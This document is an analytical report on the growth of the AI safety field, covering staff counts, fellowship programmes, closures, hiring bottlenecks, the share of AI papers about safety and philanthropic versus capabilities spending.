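Britain set up its AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time it hosted an international summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute that month, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. McAleese lists 75 FTEs at the British institute, 50 at the European office and 10 at the American institute. These 135 FTEs make up 12% of the whole field and 31% of the total at organisations that began in 2023 or later, though the European figure may be too high.

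Governments' effect on the field's growth is clearer than ChatGPT's because these jobs wouldn't exist without governments, though the people in them might still have worked on AI safety elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose courses and fellowships train people for policy work, reported in 2025 that alumni had gone to the UK AI Security Institute, the US Senate and Google DeepMind, and that it had taken its largest cohort of year-long visitors (GovAI). If the UK institute hires someone who would otherwise have gone to Google DeepMind, the field grows only if Google DeepMind hires someone else.

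### Training programmes

The best-documented programme is MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. Its *Summer 2025* page lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and its *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the most so far. MATS then added an autumn round as part of a move to three fellowships a year.

ARENA runs a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills safety researchers need. SPAR, which is part-time and remote, expected to take more than 200 people for over 80 projects in autumn 2025. It offered more than 130 projects the following spring, enough for about 325 people at the same ratio of people to projects.

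| Round | Applicants | Places | Known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about 2,200 | about 120 | none yet |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 30 | 4 of 29 participants in hiring processes at the end |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 35 offers, 26 finished | 6 had full-time safety jobs lined up |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | unknown | over 200 | unknown |

ARENA had received about 330 and then 280 applications in the two rounds before these. The trend at MATS is less clear. Ryan Kidd, one of its leaders, has written that fellowship applications were growing by 80% a year, and that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS had 98 fellows in summer 2025, which implies about 2,300 applicants, slightly more than for summer 2026. Growth therefore seems to have stalled, perhaps because applicants had more programmes to choose from.

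### How many trainees stay?

MATS advertised its summer 2026 round by saying that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded start-ups. An earlier advertisement gave the same percentages only for people who graduated before 2025, who had had more time to find a job. If 80% of all 446 fellows from MATS's first four years worked in the field, that would be about 357 people, more than the entire increase of 327 in McAleese's technical count from 2022 to 2025.

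MATS alumni can't explain all of that rise, since some work on governance and others would have joined the field anyway. According to the earlier advertisement, more than 200 alumni were also at eight named employers "and more". McAleese's list includes all of the eight except the think tank RAND, and the other seven have a total of 195 technical and 45 governance FTEs. Either "and more" covers a lot of other employers, or McAleese's figures for the AI companies are far too low, as the companies themselves would probably say.

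The other evidence on alumni is mixed:

- MATS surveyed 36 people who had stayed on for an extension in spring 2024. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. A third were independent researchers, whom McAleese's 2025 list leaves out.
- In a 2024 survey, three alumni reported working on AI capabilities, and one described a university post on topics other than alignment.
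- In a 2025 survey with 123 responses, MATS's summary puts the share at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more. The table on the same page implies 95%, and also that 81% work at leading AI companies. Some of the answers probably went into the wrong categories.

MATS acknowledges that the 2025 survey overrepresents successful alumni, since they are more likely to reply. MATS also asked respondents how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two people named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. Better skills might enlarge the field by leading an employer to create a job, but a better résumé may just help one applicant beat another to an existing job.

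ARENA's effect on headcount is even less certain. All six people who had a job by the end of the summer 2026 course had accepted it before they arrived, and eight of the 26 participants already worked in AI safety or had come from another fellowship. Two others said that attending had led to a hiring process they were still in. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken an average of 9.6 weeks, which suggests the course saved them about a month each, although one thought its main benefit was the structure to do the work at all.

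AI companies now train people too. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's page, more than 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full time. Fellows do research while they train. In one project that Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference.

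The MATS percentage can't apply to trainees in general. If 80% of the roughly 2,000 fellows expected in 2026 found jobs in the field, they would add 1,600 people in a year, but McAleese's total grew by only about 250 a year from 2022 to 2025. Some fellows must be taking several programmes, and many probably won't find such a job.

Programmes create some jobs through the organisations their alumni start. MATS alumni co-founded Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex, which together have 29 FTEs on McAleese's list. Those jobs are more direct evidence of growth than a fellow joining an existing team, though the founders might have met and started something without MATS.

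People also disagree about what kind of researcher the programmes produce. In a discussion with Kidd, a critic with long experience as a grantmaker said that half of recent MATS fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that fellows' technical ability had risen on several measures, including mentors' ratings, and that MATS had moved from theory towards experiments. If the critic is even partly right, some of the growth in safety research is in ordinary machine-learning research at safety organisations.

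### Closures

Three technical groups on McAleese's list, with 25 FTEs between them, closed in 2024. Organisations that began in 2023 or later have about ten times as many FTEs.

The Future of Humanity Institute had 10 of the 25. Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and it closed in April 2024. Its problem was its relationship with the university rather than a lack of donors. Part of it survives in the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021 and has 40 FTEs on McAleese's list.

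The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stayed open but moved away from alignment research, which its leaders had concluded was very unlikely to succeed in time. They turned to persuading governments and the public to stop the development of more powerful AI. For 2024, McAleese removes 10 technical researchers at MIRI from the count and adds 5 people in advocacy.

The third was a 5-person group at New York University led by Sam Bowman, who went to Anthropic. Teams can also shrink without closing. McAleese's figure for technical safety researchers at OpenAI fell from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025, after the company dissolved its Superalignment team.

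### Money, places or supervisors?

The field's programmes had more applicants than places in 2025 and 2026, so a lack of people who wanted to join did not hold the field back. MATS had about 18 applicants for every place in summer 2026, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes the same excess across programmes. Some fellowships still leave places unfilled, so having many applicants doesn't guarantee enough suitable ones.

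The most commonly cited limit on the field's growth is a shortage of experienced supervisors. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He concluded that even organisations with money to hire couldn't take on many juniors, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of the work drops. They therefore looked for people who could already work alone, and relied heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trusted. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could do well without close supervision. Teichman says the interviews are impressions. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion because it trains researchers.

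This limit could be strict. If each senior researcher trains two juniors at a time, and juniors take five years to become senior, the number of seniors triples every five years, which is growth of 25% a year. The example is invented, but it illustrates why a field that trains all its own supervisors can't grow at 45% a year for long unless people learn very quickly. It can grow faster by recruiting experienced people. Twelve of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course had a doctorate or were working towards one, many in other subjects. AI companies do something similar when they move their existing engineers into jobs putting safety methods into products.

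MATS's own figures fit less well with a shortage of supervisors. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors and MATS used 57. Kidd says it accepted 27% of mentor applicants for the following winter, down from all of them in summer 2022. The number of fellows per mentor also fell, from 1.7 in summer 2025 to 1.2 in summer 2026. So many people were willing to supervise someone for three months. Perhaps few of them were good enough, or perhaps the shortage is of people who can supervise an employee for years.

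Lack of money limits growth in some parts of the field, but elsewhere money can be available and still not reach new groups because grantmakers are short of time. Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that grantmakers have held back the growth of young organisations, sometimes deliberately. He founded an organisation that depends on grants and acknowledges the conflict of interest, but some funders describe a similar bottleneck. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and says they leave promising opportunities unfunded because they don't have time. His former colleague Jake Mendel has written about projects the funder isn't doing: "we don't have enough capacity to think about it much". The shortage has begun to ease. Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI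 safety team in a year, and another funder, Longview Philanthropy, went from 4 grantmakers to 10.

The evidence suggests that different employers face different limits. A new organisation needs a grantmaker's attention before it can hire anyone, while an established one with money needs senior staff. Some of the largest organisations in Teichman's interviews had money and senior staff but couldn't grow because their own rules capped staff numbers. More places for trainees would help least, unless the programmes taught people to work without supervision.

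AI agents may make this harder. Teichman's interviewees expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to write code and run experiments, and more people who could choose good research questions and spot bad work by an AI system. People usually learn those skills by spending years as juniors.

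## What share of AI papers is about safety?

Safety accounted for about 3% of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024, using a broad definition of safety, and 8.3% of the papers accepted by two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, using a narrower one. The second figure is higher despite the narrower definition, mainly because it covers a later year and safety's share has risen quickly.

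### The Emerging Technology Observatory's 2%

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, one of the think tanks on McAleese's list. In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 AI safety articles were published between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the total number of AI articles at about 1.2 million. Those rounded numbers give 2.5%, but ETO's breakdown by subject implies a total nearer 1.24 million, so the unrounded share was probably about 2.4%.

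Over those years, the number of safety articles grew by 315% and the number of AI articles by 121%, so safety's share almost doubled. Safety articles averaged 33 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, and together they received about 5% of all citations to AI research.

The best-known national figures come from Semafor, which had early access to ETO's study. *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021 were about safety, compared with 1% of Chinese papers. ETO's own percentages roughly confirm this. American authors contributed to 40% of the safety articles but 18% of all AI articles, so safety's share of American research was 2.2 times the world average (40/18), or a little over 5%. Chinese authors contributed to 12% of the safety articles and 25% of all AI articles,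 which gives about 1.2%.

Semafor also noted that the Georgetown center had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. ETO chose a definition that makes the share of safety research look larger, although someone who wants more money for the field might prefer it to look small.

### What ETO counts as safety

ETO counts research that focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment, robustness and monitoring, but also explainability (showing why a system reached a decision), bias, and ways to make a system meet a particular fairness standard. If a bank's credit-scoring model discriminates illegally against some applicants, research on fixing it counts, because ETO assumes the bank didn't intend the discrimination.

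The definition excludes abstract ethics and most research on privacy and public policy. For example, an article arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI developers to adopt probably wouldn't count, but one describing how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably would.

The resulting field is much wider than the one McAleese counted. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data for 2019 to 2024 include the German engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Prominent groups of papers in the 2024 study dealt with gender bias and algorithmic fairness, and with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model.

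Nobody could read 1.2 million articles, so ETO used a statistical model to find the ones about safety. ETO's *Documentation* describes the steps:

1. Staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as relevant to safety or not.
2. They wrote 83 simple rules for guessing the label, mostly searches for particular words, and applied them to those articles and 15,000 unlabelled ones.
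3. They trained a model on the resulting rough labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in their collection.

ETO tested the model on some of the articles that people had labelled. Of the articles it marked as safety, 73% really were (its precision), and it found 80% of the safety articles (its recall). If those rates held for the whole collection, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel:

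30,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 27,500

ETO's test scores may not hold for AI articles in general. The scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, compared with roughly 2% of AI articles overall. When safety articles are that rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that many of the articles labeled as safety are mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly labeled just 1% of the other articles, about 12,000 of its 30,000 safety articles would be mistakes. So 2% could be too high even on ETO's own definition.

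People had trouble applying the definition as well. Two readers independently labelled 256 of the articles and disagreed about a quarter of them.

The data also exclude any article without an English title or abstract. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website with these figures, says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publications hard to obtain. This lowers the counts of both Chinese safety articles and all Chinese AI articles, so the safety percentage could be too high or too low. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched for Chinese safety terms in an earlier version of the collection that included a major Chinese database. They found no additional groups of papers, which is weak evidence that no large Chinese-language safety literature is missing.

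### The figures for 2019 to 2024

ETO has updated its figures twice. In 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and again gave safety's share as about 2%. That share looks low, because 45,000 articles would round down to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles in those six years, and ETO had found only 1.2 million from 2017 to 2022.

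The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. The shares below are ETO's counts of safety articles divided by its counts of all AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% | 43% |
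| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

The American articles make up 21% of safety articles worldwide and 14% of AI articles. Working backwards from these percentages and the Chinese ones gives about 56,000 safety articles and 1.85 million AI articles worldwide, so about 3% of AI articles were about safety.

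Safety's share of AI articles in China was a third of America's over the whole period, but it roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, while America's rose by about a quarter. The share also varied widely between Chinese institutions. Safety made up 4.1% of AI articles from Tsinghua University, close to the American average, and 1.9% of those from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Comparing one edition with another is risky. The 2025 update implies about 13,500 American safety articles, but the latest edition has 11,829, even though it dropped 2018 and added 2024, when the field was much bigger. The fall must come from changes to the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better information about where authors work, which would affect national counts like these. The growth rates in the table are safer because they all come from one edition.

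### Where "1 to 3%" comes from

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) wrote that humanity was putting far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe, but they gave no figure. In the revised version, published in *Science* in 2024, they added an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. They cited ETO's Almanac, as of February 2024, and the study by Toner and Acharya.

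Toner and Acharya classified groups of papers that cite one another, rather than individual papers. They found 42 groups in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained one of their safety keywords. They then read samples of titles and abstracts and kept the eight groups in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant to robustness, interpretability or reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want instead of giving it a fixed goal).

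The eight groups had 15,197 of the more than 1.9 million papers in all the AI groups, or 0.8%, which the study reported as "less than 1 percent". By the study's own estimates of relevance, only about 12,700 of the 15,197 were about safety, which lowers the share of all AI papers to 0.7%. But the study also warned that many safety papers were probably in groups it hadn't included, and it described itself as initial and exploratory.

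The "1" is a rounded-up count of papers on three technical topics. The "3" probably comes from ETO's much broader count, since 30,000 out of 1.2 million papers is 2.5%. The range therefore combines two different counts and is not a margin of error around a single estimate. Both counts come from the same Georgetown center, and nearly all the papers in them predate ChatGPT.

### Papers at the leading conferences

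A more recent count, the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences. It used the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify all 55,794 papers that the three conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

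| Conference year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Three quarters of the safety papers are from the last two years, so the overall share of 4.2% doesn't reflect the current share well. The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which hadn't yet taken place. The omission probably makes little difference, because safety's share has been similar at all three conferences.

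The biggest jump came in 2024. Researchers submit papers months before a conference, so 2024 was the first year all three conferences could include work begun after ChatGPT's release.

But research may have changed less than the rise suggests. DeepSeek's model found only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. By 2021, Toner and Acharya had found a group of 4,406 papers almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Many of those papers must have appeared at these conferences, so the model probably put most of them under reliability. A 2019 paper about making an image classifier mistake a school bus for an ostrich might therefore not count as safety, while a 2026 paper about tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training would. If so, some of the growth comes from people who moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots.

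ETO's broader count supports this explanation. The number of safety articles it includes roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, while the conference count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. Fairness, explainability and adversarial examples were already established subjects at the start of this period, so a count that includes them starts from a higher base.

### What the conference papers study

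The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to judge) | 164 | 7% |
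| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11% |

Few papers cover some of the subjects closely connected with an AI takeover. There are 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, 9 on AI control and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Together these make up 4% of the safety papers and 0.2% of all the papers. Counting these topics alone is too narrow a measure of work on catastrophic risk, since interpretability, for example, could help reveal a deceptive model. Giving each paper only one topic also hides overlaps, such as those between control and monitoring. Still, someone could do most of the research in the 8.3% without thinking about catastrophe.

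The count does not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this badly. It also includes no comparison with human labels, so it has no error rate like ETO's. The model's instructions were adjusted until its classifications seemed fair to those doing the count, and its reasoning for every paper is published, so anyone can check individual cases. The model marked only 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety, so at most about 0.3% of that year's papers were wrongly marked as safety. Mistakes are more likely in 2026, when many more papers are about language models and the line between safety and ordinary improvement is harder to draw.

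The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. This lowers safety's share only if safety researchers use these formats more than other AI researchers. They probably do, since even well-known interpretability work often appears only on a company's website.

Another LessWrong post, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, gives an idea of how many safety papers the conferences miss. Its author started with about 350 safety papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then selected those it could confidently classify as safety papers. The database has grown to nearly 4,000 papers, about three times the conference count for 2020 to 2025. The author suspects that most of them are not substantive, and that academics wrote them mainly to build their reputations.

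### Why the shares differ so much

The conference count gives a much higher share than ETO's 2%, mostly because it includes 2025 and 2026, which ETO's data don't cover. From 2019 to 2024, safety made up 1.9% of the conference papers, compared with 3% in ETO's data for the same years, as one would expect given the conference count's narrower definition. The conference share then rose to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

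| Source | Years | What counts as safety | Which papers form the total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | up to 2021 | three technical topics | 1.9 million papers in AI groups | 0.8% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2024 | advanced AI and misalignment | 31,566 papers at three conferences | 1.9% |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | broad, with fairness and explainability | about 1.2 million English-language articles | 2.4% |
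| Roytburg and Miller | 2020–2025 | papers with safety terms but no ethics terms | 102,329 papers at twelve conferences | 2.8% |
| ETO | 2019–2024 | broad, with fairness and explainability | about 1.85 million English-language articles | 3.0% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2026 | advanced AI and misalignment | 11,979 papers at two conferences | 8.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020–March 2025 | safety and reliability | 9,439 generative AI papers from selected companies and universities | 12.5% |

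Safety's share also depends on what counts as AI research. ETO's total of 1.85 million articles includes those that apply AI to other subjects, and ETO counts nearly 200,000 on medicine alone. A system that finds tumours in scans does little to make advanced AI more powerful, so it is strange to compare such work with safety research. If no safety articles were medical, removing medicine would raise safety's share from 3.0% to 3.4%. Strauss and his colleagues used a much narrower total, counting only generative AI research at leading institutions, which helps explain why their share is the highest in the table.

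The conference figures are therefore better for comparing safety research with the research that makes leading models more capable, though many conference papers have little to do with leading models too. ETO's figures are better for AI research as a whole. Neither set of figures includes the capabilities research that AI companies keep secret.

The conference share under ETO's definition is unknown, but it would be above 8.3% in 2026, because some of the papers classed as explainability or fairness would count too.

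### Who writes the safety papers

People outside the organisations and funders known for AI safety now write most conference papers on it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked each match to separate real connections from passing mentions.

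In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available did, or 16%. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable percentage, but the share was also higher across all the years before 2026, at about a third. Those years account for about 450 of the roughly 600 connected safety papers. Connected papers grew from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, while unconnected ones grew from 4 to 804 and made up 85% of the total increase.

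The search missed an estimated 10% of connections, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17%. But the list is broad in some ways, since it includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a paper can qualify just because its acknowledgments name a funder. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder.

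MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's number is probably too high, because the method sometimes credited a university or institute with leading a paper that its members had only helped with or supervised. The rule for companies was stricter. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

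The finding fits the evidence that lists of safety organisations miss many academics. Outsiders accounted for 84% of the conference papers, but their share of all safety research is probably lower because counting papers favours academics. Their share of researchers may also differ from 84%.

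## How do safety and capabilities research compare in people and money?

In 2025 there were roughly 260 to 350 AI researchers of all kinds for every technical safety researcher. The ratio falls to about 9 to 1 if you count only the technical staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Philanthropists committed about $500 million to AI safety in 2025, while OpenAI alone expected to spend about $9 billion on computing for research and development. Ratios of capabilities money to safety money range between about 100 to 1 and 10,000 to 1, mainly because they compare different quantities.

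### The claim of 100,000 capabilities researchers

In the 2022 thread where Todd estimated that there were about 100 technical safety researchers, he also said that more than 100,000 researchers worked on AI capabilities, a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1. He later raised his safety estimate to 300, which lowered the ratio to about 333 to 1 even though the actual number of researchers hadn't changed.

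His 100,000 is close to Leech's 2020 estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI, so it probably covers much the same group, everyone who does AI research. McAleese cited the claim in a footnote to his 2022 count but disagreed with it, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers. His own estimate was therefore "far lower", though he didn't give a number, and he still thought safety researchers were almost certainly the smaller group.

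McAleese has a point, since someone who trains an existing kind of model to spot crop disease in photographs does AI research but does nothing to make the next GPT more capable. However, the same test would also shrink the safety field, because many people at safety organisations don't advance safety research either. A commenter on McAleese's count mentioned Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of a field's output comes from the square root of the number of its contributors. Applying it to both groups leaves about 316 of the 100,000 and 25 of McAleese's 604 technical safety researchers in 2025, or 13 to 1. The rule is too crude to make that ratio reliable, but a strict test clearly gives a very different ratio when applied to both groups.

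### Wide and narrow totals for 2025

Todd's figure of 100,000 researchers is for 2022. In ETO's data, the number of AI articles grew by about 17% a year from 2017 to 2022, and the three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 29% more papers each year from 2019 to 2025. If the number of researchers grew at similar rates, it reached 160,000 to 210,000 by 2025.

A narrow estimate of capabilities staff counts technical employees at three companies who don't work on safety. In September 2025, OpenAI had about 3,000 employees, Anthropic 1,500 to 1,900 and Google DeepMind perhaps 4,000. About 61% of Anthropic's employees were technical around then. If the share was similar at the other two, the three companies had about 5,200 technical staff who didn't work on safety. This estimate leaves out Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer, but it includes engineers who build phone apps and billing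 systems.

*Safety Spending at Scale*, an unsigned web page on how much money the safety field could absorb, repeats a higher, unsourced estimate that 5,000 to 10,000 researchers worldwide can contribute to the most advanced AI.

| Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 160,000 to 210,000 AI researchers of all kinds, 2025 | 604 technical FTEs | 260 to 350 to 1 |
| 100,000 AI researchers of all kinds, 2022 | 604 technical FTEs | 166 to 1 |
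| 10,000 able to contribute to the most advanced AI | 604 technical FTEs | 17 to 1 |
| 5,200 technical staff at three companies | 604 technical FTEs | 9 to 1 |
| 5,200 technical staff at three companies | 85 technical safety researchers at the same companies | 61 to 1 |
| about 6,000 technical staff at four companies, March 2026 | 373 safety staff at the same companies | 16 to 1 |

The ratio of 166 to 1 compares a wide count of AI researchers with a narrow count of safety researchers. A professor who spends a third of her time on jailbreaks, for example, is one of the 100,000 AI researchers but not one of the 604 safety researchers. The gap is much smaller when both counts use a wide definition. About 3% of AI articles are about safety by ETO's definition, and if the same share of researchers work on safety, there are about 32 other AI researchers for each safety researcher.

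The ratio of 9 to 1 has the opposite fault, because it compares safety researchers at universities, charities and government institutes with the staff of three companies. The last two rows are the fairest comparisons, because both groups work for the same employers. Their ratios still differ by a factor of four, mostly because Glass.ai defined safety work much more broadly than McAleese did.

### Are capabilities researchers multiplying faster?

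One reader of McAleese's 2025 count thought the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety researchers. According to figures the reader quoted, OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, Anthropic and DeepMind had each more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers had doubled roughly every two years.

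| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff, tenfold in four years | 78% |
| A company that triples in four years | 32% |
| Papers that double every two years | 41% |
| Papers accepted by three leading conferences, 2021 to 2025 | 27% |
| Technical safety researchers, about 180 in 2021 to 600 in 2025 | 35% |

Excluding OpenAI, 30 to 40% fairly summarizes the reader's figures, although the growth in papers looks too high compared with the conference data. The 21% is a poor comparison because it also covers the slower years from 2010 to 2020. The number of safety researchers grew by about 35% a year over the same four years as the reader's staff figures, but the 2021 starting figure is only a rough interpolation.

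The safety field therefore seems to have kept up with AI research in general, but not with OpenAI. If OpenAI grew steadily from 300 to 3,000 employees, it had about 530 in 2022. McAleese estimated that 20 of them, or roughly 4%, were technical safety researchers. His estimate for 2025 was 15, or 0.5%. Both estimates are guesses with wide ranges, but they would have to be very wrong for the share to have risen.

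The leading companies have grown even faster since then. Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, far above any rate in the safety series. The technical share of its employees fell, but its technical staff probably still grew by more than 100% a year.

### What philanthropists spend on safety

80,000 Hours estimated that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and billions on making AI more capable. If capabilities spending was $5 billion, it was about 100 times the spending on reducing catastrophic risks.

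By 2025 the safety figure was roughly ten times higher. The best primary source is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. Its biosecurity grants are separate and totaled $65 million in 2025.

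Figures for the other funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (last updated 1 November 2026) by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects. Manifund describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the investor Jaan Tallinn, the table below includes only the 2025 grants for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the fund's 89 recommended organisations using their websites, and put AI's share at 86%, or about $30 million.

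| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Notes on the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | $1 billion | includes grants that last several years |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | a target from a job advertisement, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | an upper limit for all its causes |
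| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100 million | over $60 million raised or given by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | $64 million | all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45 million | its first round of grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | from private communications |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million | |
| **Total** | **about $500 million** | **about $1.85 billion** | |

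The 2025 total is fairly reliable. Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving, whose own figure is $351 million, because Manifund added up two of the funder's public grant lists, one of which is a general fund for catastrophic risks. Neither figure is clearly right. Manifund's may include grants that have little to do with AI, while Coefficient Giving's is for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and may leave out much of its policy work.

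The 2026 total is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biological defences and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of the grants. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare. If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion, but every other funder's target is replaced with what it had already given or raised by the autumn, or with its 2025 figure, the total is about $1.3 billion.

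Grant commitments also differ from annual spending, because a grant can cover several years. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Its largest ever AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to the field in 2025, but Resolution will presumably take years to spend it.

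Dividing the money by the number of people gives a rough check. McAleese's total of 1,104 people is about 860 without staff at AI companies and government institutes. If philanthropists had paid for all 860, $500 million would be about $580,000 each, which is a lot for a field of mostly non-profits and universities. Some of the money was for later years, some went to training programmes, and some probably paid people McAleese missed.

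Money can also grow much faster than staff. McAleese put Redwood's staff at 10 people in 2025, and the new grant is worth $3.5 million a year per person. Redwood will have to hire, buy a lot of computing, or both. Coefficient Giving says it has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can compete for top researchers, so tripling its grants won't triple their staff.

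### What governments and companies spend on safety

McAleese lists 135 people at the British, American and European government institutes. Assuming each costs $200,000 to $400,000 a year, they would cost $27 million to $54 million a year in total, excluding computing and grants. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a higher guess for governments, $100 million to $200 million, but that figure includes standards work and military evaluation.

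Governments also fund outside researchers. Britain's institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so adding the whole amount to a government total would count some money twice. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on topics such as interpretability and control.

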